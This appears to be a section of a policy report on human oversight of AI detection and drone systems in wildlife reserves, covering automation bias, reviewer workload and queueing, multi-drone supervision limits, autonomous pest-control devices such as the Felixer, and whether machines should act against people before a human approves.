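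The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals on a different kind of error, discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two job or loan applicants 12 times. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, explained that the generic one could lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic had affected its grades.

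Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Even when the AI strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The generic AI still shifted their choices against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. Participants also overrode even the fair AI to choose applicants they liked.

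In both experiments, most people did not simply copy the machine. How well they resisted its errors differed, probably because the errors were of different kinds. A cadet could check a wing tip against a guide, but a banker looking at one pair of applicants could not see that the AI had marked women down across hundreds of pairs. Even after a warning, she had no way to know which choice to change. In a reserve, an officer may notice that the detector has mistaken a warthog for a poacher, but not that it flags people from one village twice as often as everyone else. To find that pattern, someone has to check the records of many alerts.

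### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that many rules on human oversight do more harm than good. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. The policies assume that officials can recognise and correct bad outputs, but the research suggests that they often can't. An agency can then justify adopting a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who approves its outputs, and blame her when something goes wrong.

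Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the decision is suited to an algorithm at all and that the proposed oversight works in practice. Green would also let the public review and reject the plan. Walter (2023) similarly recommends human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* adds that people sometimes introduce errors into accurate or fair outputs, and that people and AI together rarely do better than AI alone. This is a good argument against asking an officer to recheck the software's result using only the same thermal image. It is weaker when she has information the software lacks, such as a radio call from a ranger who says he is beside that fence.

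Human reviewers do sometimes catch mistakes. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions operators who took over from autonomous cars heading for danger and British child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. Green's argument therefore does not establish that human review is useless, but it does mean that a park should not cite an officer's approval in defence of its detector until it has tested whether officers reject the detector's mistakes.

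### How well the findings apply to rangers

None of these experiments tested rangers. The evidence only partly supports the idea that experienced staff would do much better than students, who have brief training and little at stake. The cadets did better than the public, but wrong AI suggestions have made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and specialists who read mammograms still missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

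The tasks also differ. Laboratory searches usually use still pictures shown for about two seconds each, whereas lifeguards and control-room staff watch moving scenes for hours. Paavola and Moore (2025) therefore studied continuous monitoring in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*. Movement may make a poacher easier to notice than a tool in a cluttered picture, but one intruder in several weeks is far rarer than any target in the main experiment by Wolfe and colleagues.

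An officer can also ask for more evidence, which most participants could not do. The aircraft test allowed only two answers, while a reserve's rules can let her hold an alert until a drone or a patrol leader reports back. The same failures will almost certainly occur in a control room, but the percentages could be quite different, so each agency needs to measure its own.

### Do the remedies work?

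An officer could record her own verdict before she sees the software's. This sounds promising because it makes her look at the image first, but the aircraft experiments cannot show how much it helps, because every participant answered before receiving advice. Members of the public still followed nearly a fifth of the wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, so answering first does not prevent all such errors. It also suits some alerts better than others. An officer can judge a picture before she sees the label "poacher, 87%", but she already knows from the picture's arrival that the software found something.

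Showing uncertainty affects some reviewers' decisions. In some rounds of the aircraft test, the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases with the well-tested advisers and 4.6 per cent with the others, according to Kahn and colleagues. Members of the public showed practically no difference, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The advice was right or wrong at random regardless of its description, so the result shows that cadets paid attention to the label but not that it made them more accurate. A park should use a figure it has measured itself, such as "31 of the last 100 alerts like this were real", and train officers to use it.

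A park can test whether officers reject the software's mistakes by planting alerts it knows to be false. If it hides 50 of them among the ordinary alerts over a few months, an officer who wrongly accepts 5 per cent will approve two or three, while one who accepts 20 per cent will approve about ten. Planting alerts known to show intruders means officers see intruders more often, which should counter the tendency to miss them when they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce such misses worked. The successful method, short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right, also increased false alarms.

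The test alerts must resemble the cases that matter. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that adding other, less important targets was not a good cure in continuous search. An officer who practises on pictures of men with rifles may get no better at spotting a man lying in long grass. Test alerts could also send out a drone or a patrol, so the software should cancel each one as soon as the officer answers, before either can leave.

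Some of the oldest evidence supports rotating reviewers. According to Noyes's short history of the subject, Mackworth found that shorter working periods, breaks and feedback all improved vigilance. Since accuracy fell within half an hour, an eight-hour shift in front of one screen is a poor design. A reserve with two people on duty could have them swap between watching video and other work every 30 minutes. A reserve with only one officer would do better to let her sleep near an alarm than to record her as a continuous observer. Rotation should do little to reduce automation bias, because a fresh officer can also follow a wrong alert.

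The results on second reviewers seem to conflict. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later study that two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, and Wolfe and colleagues tried having two people search together without success. But in a laboratory mammogram task in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, two observers ("double reading") missed significantly fewer targets than one. People who work side by side may share each other's assumptions, or each may expect the other to be careful, which could explain the conflict, so the safer design is to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer.

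How much a separate second look adds depends on why the first reviewer missed the target. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite evidence that misses in a simple letter search are largely random, so missing a target once hardly changes the chance of missing it again. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of real intruders at random and either can raise the alarm, both will miss only 9 per cent. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found that people missed something on both viewings in 17.8 per cent of one type of display, more than chance could explain. Some targets are just hard to see, such as a man under thick trees, and for these a second camera angle would help more than a second reviewer looking at the same picture.

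Training and appeals to responsibility have had mixed results. In the crew study by Skitka and colleagues, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In a study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Making other pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect, so warning officers that they will answer for every mistake may achieve little. Telling people that a rare target is important doesn't help much either, because they have little voluntary control over how they search, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

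The pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that had never appeared. An officer who says after an accident that she saw a rifle may sincerely believe it, and only the stored image can show whether she is right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. A park could do this before anything goes wrong by reviewing the images from ten of an officer's closed alerts with her each month, including some she dismissed, and showing her what the patrol found.

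## How many alerts and drones can one person supervise?

Most tests of human reviewers present one picture or one aircraft at a time. In a control room, an officer may have to handle several alerts and several drones at once, and she can fall behind even if she judges each one well. An agency can estimate her limits with two fairly simple calculations, one for the drones she supervises and one for the alerts awaiting her decision.

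### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of drones or robots one operator can supervise without neglecting any. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance.

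Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can safely patrol a fence for 180 seconds without attention, and an officer then needs 45 seconds to check its picture and set its next leg. During those 180 seconds she can attend to four other drones, so her fan-out, the number of drones she can supervise, is 180 ÷ 45 + 1, or 5.

This calculation assumes that she turns to each drone the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell add the drone's waiting time to the interaction time in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). If each drone waits 30 seconds, the fan-out is 180 ÷ (45 + 30) + 1, or 3.4, so she can supervise three drones.

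Neglect time also depends on what the drone is doing. It might be three minutes over empty bush, but a drone flying close to a frightened man needs constant attention, so its neglect time is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one, however good the controls are. An agency therefore needs a separate limit on drones per operator for each kind of flight, and a rule for what the other drones do when one of them finds a person.

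Even with waiting time included, the result is an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich note that an operator has to remember what each robot is doing, so every extra robot makes the others harder to manage. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) describes a study in which the two most common models both overestimated what operators achieved. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. An officer who doesn't trust a drone will check it every minute even if it could fly alone for three.

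*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out. But that result comes from mathematics and simulation and depends partly on how software orders the operator's tasks. It is better evidence of what good scheduling might allow than of how many drones a tired officer will manage.

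### Experiments with simulated drones

Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, to supervise four simulated drones attacking targets. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed routes when something unexpected happened. Each person used one of four versions of the planning software in two half-hour sessions. The easier session had seven events that required a new plan, and the harder one had 13.

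The researchers measured three kinds of delay. Once an operator selected a drone in trouble, they took 81.5 seconds on average to solve its problem. Drones that had to queue behind another waited 35 seconds, and those whose problems the operator had not noticed waited almost four and a half minutes. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

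Including the delays reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

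Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so an agency should not copy the number of seconds. Still, the unnoticed delays were large enough to give an agency good reason to pay for a clear signal that a drone needs attention before paying for faster controls.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine earlier studies of drones, missiles and air traffic control. Operators managed four or five vehicles when the software handled some of the navigation and needed their approval for its plans. They managed 8 to 12 only when the vehicles navigated by themselves or the system acted unless someone vetoed it. The review also cites an estimate that performance is best with two to four combat drones and falls off beyond about five.

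The higher numbers are a poor guide for a reserve. Two of the studies behind them involved missiles or similar weapons that fly one way at high speed and leave little for an operator to do. The third concerned air traffic controllers, who have pilots to help them. An agency could reach such numbers by replacing approval with a veto, but each officer would then decide less about each drone.

### One pilot with four or six drones

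The FAA's rules for small drones bar a pilot from flying several at once, so American operators need a waiver to do it. For public safety agencies, the FAA typically sets the limit at about four drones per pilot, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an advertisement by the drone maker Skydio, reports that Las Vegas police received approval for four in September 2025, the New York Power Authority in January 2026, and 12 more police forces and sheriff's offices after that.

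Skydio's examples suggest that a pilot with four drones in the air seldom has to watch four scenes at once. In one example, a second drone flies out to relieve the first when the first one's battery runs low. In another, the pilot sends a second drone to a new call while the first flies itself home. Supervising four drones may therefore take little more attention than supervising one or two.

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for the company Deus X Defense took effect in June 2026 and allows four drones on planned routes inside electronic boundaries. The pilot may take manual control in abnormal situations and must clearly mark each controller to show which drone it flies, a simple precaution that any control room could copy. A second *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), issued to Enhanced Patrol in August, allows six drones through a single flight management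 system. Each drone needs its own independent means of ending the flight safely if the control system fails.

Both waivers prohibit hovering or loitering over people who are not involved in the operation, so neither is evidence that one pilot can safely keep four or six drones above suspects. The limits also do not cover how many alerts the pilot may have to judge while flying.

Companies are already planning around such ratios. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, claims that one pilot with six drones in the air at once can support at least 18 installed systems, because each drone can fly up to eight hours a day, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. This works if the flights are spread evenly over 24 hours. If a storm sets off all 18 systems at once, 12 of the drones will have to wait.

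The FAA's proposed rules for long-distance drone flights would limit fleet size under some permits but would not set how many drones one person may supervise. The limits are 50 drones for demonstrations and one for recreation, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would evaluate each proposal to fly several drones individually. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026 and had been under regulatory review since July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

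### The review queue

Alerts form a queue because a person can think about only one difficult problem at a time. Suppose they arrive at random and one reviewer handles 60 an hour on average, some in a few seconds and others in several minutes. If she takes them in order, the mean time from alert to verdict, in hours, is:

Mean time = 1 ÷ (alerts she can handle per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

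The mean time is 3 minutes (1/20 of an hour) at 40 alerts an hour and 12 minutes (1/5 of an hour) at 55.

| Alerts per hour | Share of her time taken up | Mean time to a verdict | One alert in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 40 | 67% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |

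Going from 40 to 55 alerts adds about 38 per cent to her work, but each alert takes four times as long to clear. At 55, she has so little spare time that she can hardly catch up after a busy spell. At 60 or more, the queue and the delay keep growing.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A reviewer who can handle at most 60 alerts an hour would reach that threshold at 42, and a manager who sent her 55 would push her well past it. Even at 42 she would need breaks.

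Real times may be shorter or longer than those in the table. If every review took exactly one minute, the mean time at 55 alerts an hour would fall to six and a half minutes. But alerts from a fence rarely arrive independently, because one gust of wind can set off a line of cameras. An agency should therefore plan for its busiest 15 minutes as well as its average night.

### How far a suspect gets

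A man who sets off a fence sensor and keeps walking at five kilometres an hour covers 250 metres if the verdict on the alert takes 3 minutes, and a kilometre if it takes 12. A drone three kilometres away then needs about two and a quarter minutes to reach the sensor. By the time it arrives, he could be up to about 440 metres from the sensor after the faster verdict, or up to about 1.2 kilometres after the slower one.

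The search area grows with the square of the distance, from about 60 hectares to about 440. Mongabay calculated a search rate of a little over a hectare a second. At that rate, searching the smaller area takes about a minute and the larger one nearly seven. He would keep walking during the search, and trees could hide him from the camera.

At sea, the deadline for a decision may be the moment a vessel leaves a country's fishing zone, because hot pursuit is lawful only if it begins while the ship is still inside. A vessel making ten knots, roughly the top speed of the *Saiga*, covers the last three nautical miles of the zone in 18 minutes. If the supervisor takes 12 minutes to reach a verdict instead of 3, the time left to reach the ship and signal it to stop falls from 15 minutes to 6.

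Alerts about cleared land, like IBAMA's, can usually wait for days. An agency that also receives urgent alerts, such as one about a person at a fence, should keep the two kinds in separate queues, or at least prevent a backlog of old clearings from delaying the urgent alerts.

### What people do when they fall behind

If 90 alerts arrive in an hour, a reviewer can keep up only by spending an average of 40 seconds or less on each. Her manager might see from the log that she answered every alert on time and conclude that the system was working well. The manager could detect rushed reviews if the log also recorded how long each image was open.

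A supervisor might also start approving whatever the software proposes. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated combat drones in which operators had grown used to accepting the drones' proposals, which were usually correct, and as a result struck more objects that were not targets. A control room can make automatic approval harder by requiring a separate approval for each alert, at least for any action against a person.

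Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after hearing too many alarms that need no action. Hospitals have studied it for years. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded the alarms from 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms. The audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89 per cent were false.

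Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. About 87 per cent of the alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly the more of these alarms they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. The alarms may not have caused the delay, since a nurse with many alarms may also have sicker patients. But an officer monitoring the thermal cameras in the earlier fence example would receive a similar proportion of false alerts, 96 per cent.

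In an industrial accident, alarms can arrive too fast for anyone to read. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the British Health and Safety Executive's investigation. Even a perfectly attentive, well-trained person would have had to ignore most of them.

### Ways to shorten the queue

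The table applies six remedies to the reviewer who receives 55 alerts an hour. The size of each change is illustrative.

| Remedy | Mean time to a verdict | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert threshold, so a quarter fewer arrive | 3.2 minutes | Some real intruders never reach a reviewer |
| Rank the alerts and take the most urgent tenth first | 2 minutes for those, 13 for the rest | A real alert with a low rank waits longer |
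| Group duplicates, if a fifth are repeats | 3.8 minutes | A group may hide a second person |
| Review in advance only the half that could lead to harmful actions | 1.8 minutes | Staff find other mistakes afterwards |
| Add a second reviewer who shares the queue | 1.3 minutes | Another salary |
| Ask one factual question, so a review takes 40 seconds | 1.7 minutes | The reviewer sees less of the whole situation |

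**Raising the alert threshold** is quick and easy, but staff won't know about any intruders it filters out. The agency can keep recording detections below the new threshold and check a random sample each week. If the sample contains poachers, the threshold is too high.

**Ranking** alerts helps the operator reach urgent ones in time, though it does not reduce the total work. In simulations described in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues*, robots surveyed an area much faster when software reordered the operator's queue than when she served them in order of arrival. An alert's rank should reflect how likely the offence is and how soon the chance to act will pass. It should also rise the longer the alert waits, because otherwise a low-ranked alert may never be reviewed on a busy night.

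Grouping alerts makes most sense when one person walks past five cameras. The officer then judges one incident, with five pictures as evidence instead of one. The software should reopen the incident if a later picture shows more people, since the officer might otherwise miss a ranger following a poacher along the same path.

**Sampling** suits the least serious actions, such as recording an event or sending a drone to look from a distance. Suppose an agency lets these go ahead and checks 60 of them at random each month. If 5 per cent of all such actions are mistakes, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Reviewing the sample can reveal a faulty camera or a village that attracts too many flights, but it cannot prevent the mistakes it finds, so it is unsuitable for patrols, seizures or force.

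**Adding a second reviewer** shortens the queue and cuts the mean time to about a ninth, because both people are rarely busy at once. This works only if they share one queue. If each reviews alerts from different cameras, one may sit idle while the other falls behind.

The newest idea is to have the drone **ask a factual question**. A drone that meets something it cannot interpret commonly stops and hands over the controls. *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it instead ask the operator a yes-or-no question, such as whether the smoke ahead is safe to fly through. The software first plans a route for each possible answer. If the routes hardly differ, the drone flies on without asking. If they differ a lot, a language model chooses the question that removes the most uncertainty.

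The researchers tested this in a simulated warehouse fire. Planning without questions succeeded in 77 per cent of runs. Asking about every uncertainty raised this to 100 per cent, with an average of two questions per run. The new method also succeeded in every run, with an average of 1.4 questions. In 20 trials with a real drone that had to find medicine among several boxes, asking questions raised the success rate from 35 to 100 per cent.

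Fang and colleagues did not test the alternative they criticise, handing over the controls, so their study doesn't show how much of the operator's attention a question saves. If asking a question cut interaction time from 45 to 15 seconds in the fence example, and waiting stayed at 30 seconds, fan-out would rise from 3.4 to 5. The software discards every possibility that conflicts with the operator's answer, so a careless "yes" could remove the right plan.

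The choice of question matters even more in enforcement. An officer can answer "Is a patrol due at the north gate now?" by checking a roster, but answering "Is this man a poacher?" means making the whole decision without enough time or evidence.

### Staffing a reserve day and night

Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks, after leave, sickness and training, covers 1,760 of them. A reserve that hires only three people, one for each eight-hour shift, will soon have empty shifts or exhausted officers.

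The number of posts depends on the workload. In the fence example, the thermal cameras raise about 104 alerts in a 12-hour night. If each led to a drone flight and took the duty officer ten minutes, she would need more than 17 hours, so one officer could not handle them all. If a ground sensor must confirm each alert first, about nine remain, and she can handle those in about an hour and a half.

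She would still be busy for 13 per cent of the night, so on average about one confirmed alert a night would arrive while she was dealing with another. Under the protocol for the two o'clock alert, that request passes to the supervisor after two minutes, so he could expect to be woken most nights. With two officers on duty, an alert would arrive while both were busy only about once a fortnight.

A second officer for the 12 hours of darkness adds 4,380 hours a year. The total is 13,140 hours, or the work of seven and a half people, so the reserve should hire eight. That doesn't include on-call supervisors or the rangers who go on patrol.

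Many reserves cannot afford eight people for a control room. Five similar reserves could share a control room, with three officers at night and one by day if the days are quiet. They would need ten people in total, or two per reserve, and fewer than two alerts a night across all five reserves would arrive while every officer was busy. But an officer 200 kilometres away is less likely to recognise a herder who crosses the same corner of a reserve every evening, so each reserve would have to keep its maps, permit lists and patrol rosters up to date for her. Each reserve would also need enough rangers and drones of its own to act promptly on the officer's decisions.

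## When may a machine act before a person approves?

A reserve that can't staff a control room all night may want a machine that acts without waiting for a person to approve each action. In Australia, scientists and park agencies have already tried such machines on pest animals. Underwater robots can find and inject starfish, and devices beside tracks and fences spray poison on feral cats. The reasons regulators accepted these machines for pests help show whether anything similar could be acceptable against poachers.

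### Robots that inject starfish

Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral, and an outbreak can bring thousands of them to a single reef, according to *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (2021). Divers once had to inject each starfish more than ten times to kill it. In 2014 James Cook University released a treatment that needs only one injection of bile salts, which made a robot practical. *Eliminating invasive reef species*, from Queensland University of Technology, describes the two robots the university then developed, COTSbot and its successor RangerBot. Both can steer themselves over a reef, detect starfish in their camera images and inject them.

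ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* reports that an early detector, which looked for the starfish's spiky texture, was only about 65 per cent accurate, partly because some corals are spiky too. The team later trained its software on thousands of images, and QUT now claims 99.4 per cent accuracy. QUT gives no test conditions, so the share of injections that would hit a starfish is unknown. If the robot mistook 0.6 per cent of other objects for starfish and examined 10,000 of those objects for every 20 starfish, it would make 60 wrong injections and at most 20 right ones. The harm would probably be small, since QUT says the bile salts it injects have no residual effects on the environment.

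If the software is unsure whether an object is a starfish, COTSbot photographs it for a person to check later, and the answer helps to train the software, according to *Vision-guided underwater robot to seek and destroy harmful starfish* (Carroll, 2015). The researchers also increased the robot's autonomy in stages. In many of the trials, it was tethered to a boat with Wi-Fi, and they checked every starfish it identified and approved each injection. Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that they let it act alone, while monitoring it, only after it had worked well this way.

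Anyone operating on the reef needs a permit from the marine park authority. *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef* (2024) quotes a developer of a different, remotely operated culling vehicle, who said the obstacle was funding. His trial had $30,000 and had to share a dive boat, and the crew saw only two starfish.

Divers still do the routine work. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA) says the official programme sends teams of specialist divers to between 150 and 250 reefs a year. Hollis reports in *Waging a new war on crown-of-thorns starfish* that divers were still poisoning each starfish individually in January 2026. Neither account mentions robots, so COTSbot and RangerBot are probably not part of the programme.

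### Devices that spray feral cats

The Felixer, made by the Australian company Thylation, is much more widely used. It stands beside a track or fence. Older models use lidar, a laser rangefinder, to measure the size, speed and angle of whatever passes, and newer ones add a camera with AI. If the object matches a cat or fox, the device squirts it with a gel containing 1080, a poison that the animal swallows when it grooms itself. If there is no match, the device only takes a photograph.

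The largest field trial lasted 30 months in Sturt National Park, New South Wales. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer grooming traps*, report these results, among others:

| What passed the device | Passes | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cats | 1,144 | 292 |
| Foxes | 4 | 1 |
| Red kangaroos and euros | 1,230 | 9 |
| Greater bilbies | 164 | 1 |
| Wind-blown debris and similar | 3,527 | 1 |
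| Vehicles | 2,389 | 0 |
| People | 273 | 0 |

About 96 per cent of the Felixers' firings were at cats or foxes, but this accuracy came from not firing at three in four of the cats that passed. On the most cautious setting, the older models fired at 20 to 23 per cent of cats and 0.4 per cent of kangaroos. A less strict setting raised those figures to 40 to 43 per cent of cats and 2.3 per cent of kangaroos. The AI model fired at 44 per cent of cats and at no other species, but it ran for only 601 nights. At their average rate, the older models would have made only 1.4 wrong firings in that time, so the AI model's lack of wrong firings could easily be luck.

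The share of firings at the wrong animal also depends on how common cats are. Cats were fairly common along the outer fences, but inside a fenced refuge for native animals the devices fired only twice, once at an intruding cat and once at a bilby, the kind of animal the refuge was built to protect.

The bilby was probably unharmed. Pedler and colleagues calculate that an average bilby would have to swallow one and a half cartridges to reach the dose that kills half the animals given it, and a female red kangaroo about ten. Many native species tolerate 1080 because some Australian plants contain it, so the Felixer's safety depends on the poison as well as the sensors.

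Felixers that worked in the desert made new mistakes in wetter habitats. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025) reports that they fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs, which led the makers to add the AI camera. Rangers still have to train the system at each new site, usually for several months without poison, though a national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm".

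Human error also remains, because staff still have to load and maintain the devices. In one phase of the Sturt trial, 18 of the 24 known cases of a cat surviving a firing happened because someone had loaded too few capsules. All the devices went back to the manufacturer for repair at least once.

### Permission to use poison

Australian regulators control the Felixer mainly through its poison. The trial in Sturt National Park began under a research permit, with approval from an animal ethics committee and a risk assessment by the parks service. The service allowed only the most cautious setting for the first 24 months. The national pesticides regulator registered the device in late 2022. In Western Australia, a trial by the state conservation department, DBCA, also needed approval from the Department of Health.

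*Feral cat management tool*, an Australian guide for land managers, lists the current conditions for using devices that poison feral cats automatically. Staff must complete training, put up signs and notify neighbours. Before loading poison, they must run each device in photo-only mode for at least two weeks, and they may not load it if the device wrongly identifies more than 0.5 per cent of non-target animals as targets. The regulator normally allows only ten cartridges at a time in a device that holds 20, which limits the damage a faulty unit can do before someone visits it.

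Whether a system meets the 0.5 per cent limit depends on which passes staff count. In the Sturt trial, fewer than one in a thousand of all non-target passes led to a firing, but most of those passes were mice, birds, vehicles and debris. Under the less strict setting, the rate for kangaroos alone was more than four times the limit. An alarm system's average error rate could similarly hide a high rate for herders if most people who passed were tourists.

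Felixers remain in use in 2026. Page's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* reports that an expanded trial in Western Australia, which ran for just over a year across 2025 and 2026, reduced cat activity, though scientists are still analysing the data. The Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group counts more than 180 units deployed across Australia.

### Would the same conditions hold for people, vehicles and boats?

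| What made the Felixer acceptable | Intercepting a person | Stopping a vehicle or boat |
|---|---|---|
| It acts only on what passes close in front of it | A drone would follow the person | A road gate stays in one place, but a sea chase does not |
| Any feral cat is a target | Being a person is not an offence | Entering a closed road or zone may be one |
| It is designed to ignore people | A person is the target | People are on board |
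| Most wrongly sprayed native animals would survive | No known measure harms only poachers | A closed gate causes delay, but a disabled engine can cause a wreck |
| Trials recorded thousands of passes | Few tests use realistic mixtures of people | Tracking data are plentiful, but they rarely prove an offence |

Automated action against a person meets almost none of these conditions. Action against a vehicle meets more of them in one narrow case, when a gate closes well ahead of a car on a private road. The driver can see the gate, stop and turn round, and a mistake only delays him. This exception does not cover a device that punctures his tyres at speed. A boat is harder to stop safely, because a crew without an engine may drift onto rocks long before a patrol arrives.

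Even the Felixer has trouble when the target's legal status matters, because a pet cat looks like a feral one. Owners can fit their pets with Bluetooth tags that deactivate the device. A reserve could protect its rangers in the same way, but villagers would then also have to carry tags to be safe on paths they may have used all their lives, and anyone who forgot their tag or whose battery died would become a target.

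The zero in the table also comes from too few trials to show that errors are very rare. If an error does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 273 people, the upper limit is about 1 in 90. To show that a machine would wrongly intercept fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless people, an agency would need about 30,000 passes without a mistake. If 20 people walk past each night, that would take more than four years, and a software update could make the result out of date.

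### The case for deciding in advance

Under advance authorisation, a person would set the place, hours, target and permitted action, and the machine would then act within those limits. Land managers already use the Felixer this way, and Carey's scheme for military commanders is similar.

Many reserves are remote, and a machine can work there every night in any weather. The researchers in Sturt cite this as an advantage over professional shooters, who cost about as much per cat. But mistakes are also worse at a remote site. If a drone knocks a man down ten kilometres from the nearest road, nobody will be there to treat him. Remoteness is therefore a better reason to send a camera than to use force.

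A lost radio link is another common reason for letting a drone act before a person approves. It is a good reason to let the drone fly home by itself, but giving the drone extra powers when the link fails would be dangerous, because a fault or a cheap jammer would then trigger those powers when nobody could stop it.

Speed sometimes matters. At the imaginary reserve, letting the drone take off automatically would save up to four minutes of approval time at little risk. Letting it use force automatically would save a few more minutes, but the suspect is usually still on foot inside a large reserve, so the agency has time to look first.

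The danger to rangers is probably the most serious of these reasons. Johan Jooste, a retired general who directed security in South Africa's national parks from 2012 to 2020, argues that rangers needed military tactics to face armed poachers. Ngwenya reports in *When saving rhinos means watching people* that, according to Jooste, surveillance and early warning were meant "to avoid unexpected contact and exchange of fire". An unarmed drone watching from above serves this purpose. The usual justification for force is also weaker when a machine is used, because a ranger may have to shoot to save her own life, but if poachers fire at a drone, the agency only loses an aircraft.

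### What happens when guards use force

Past killings by armed park guards suggest how much harm a mistaken interception could do. BBC journalists reported in 2017 that guards at Kaziranga National Park, a rhino reserve in the Indian state of Assam, had shot dead more people in 2015 than poachers had killed rhinos. One earlier victim was a young man with severe learning difficulties, whose father thought he had strayed into the park by mistake. Park authorities said guards shot him when he did not respond to a warning.

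The park's defenders point out that its guards meet armed gangs, often at night, and that the rhino population has grown from a handful a century ago to more than 2,000. These facts matter, but they are not evidence that a particular man was a poacher.

In November 2020, soldiers from Botswana shot dead three Namibian brothers and their cousin on the Chobe River, on the border between the two countries. Botswana's army said the men were poachers, while their families said they were fishing. The men's purpose mattered far more than their position, but a sensor would have recorded their position more easily.

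People made these decisions, so the killings are not evidence that machines would do worse. A machine would arguably do better because it feels no fear and can record everything it detects, though the recording would be useful mostly at an inquest. But a guard who hears a confused reply, or sees someone wander instead of run, has at least a chance to understand what is happening. A machine that acts on a human shape and a deadline does not use that evidence.

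People also disagree about the use of military methods in South Africa's parks. Ashwell Glasson, who studies conservation and irregular warfare, told Ngwenya that the approach goes back to colonial and apartheid rule, when the authorities organised rangers as paramilitary forces. Davyth Stewart, a law enforcement consultant, warned that treating wildlife crime as an insurgency brings in military frameworks that protect rights less, and can divert attention from the money behind the trade. Jooste calls the methods "a professional response to necessity".

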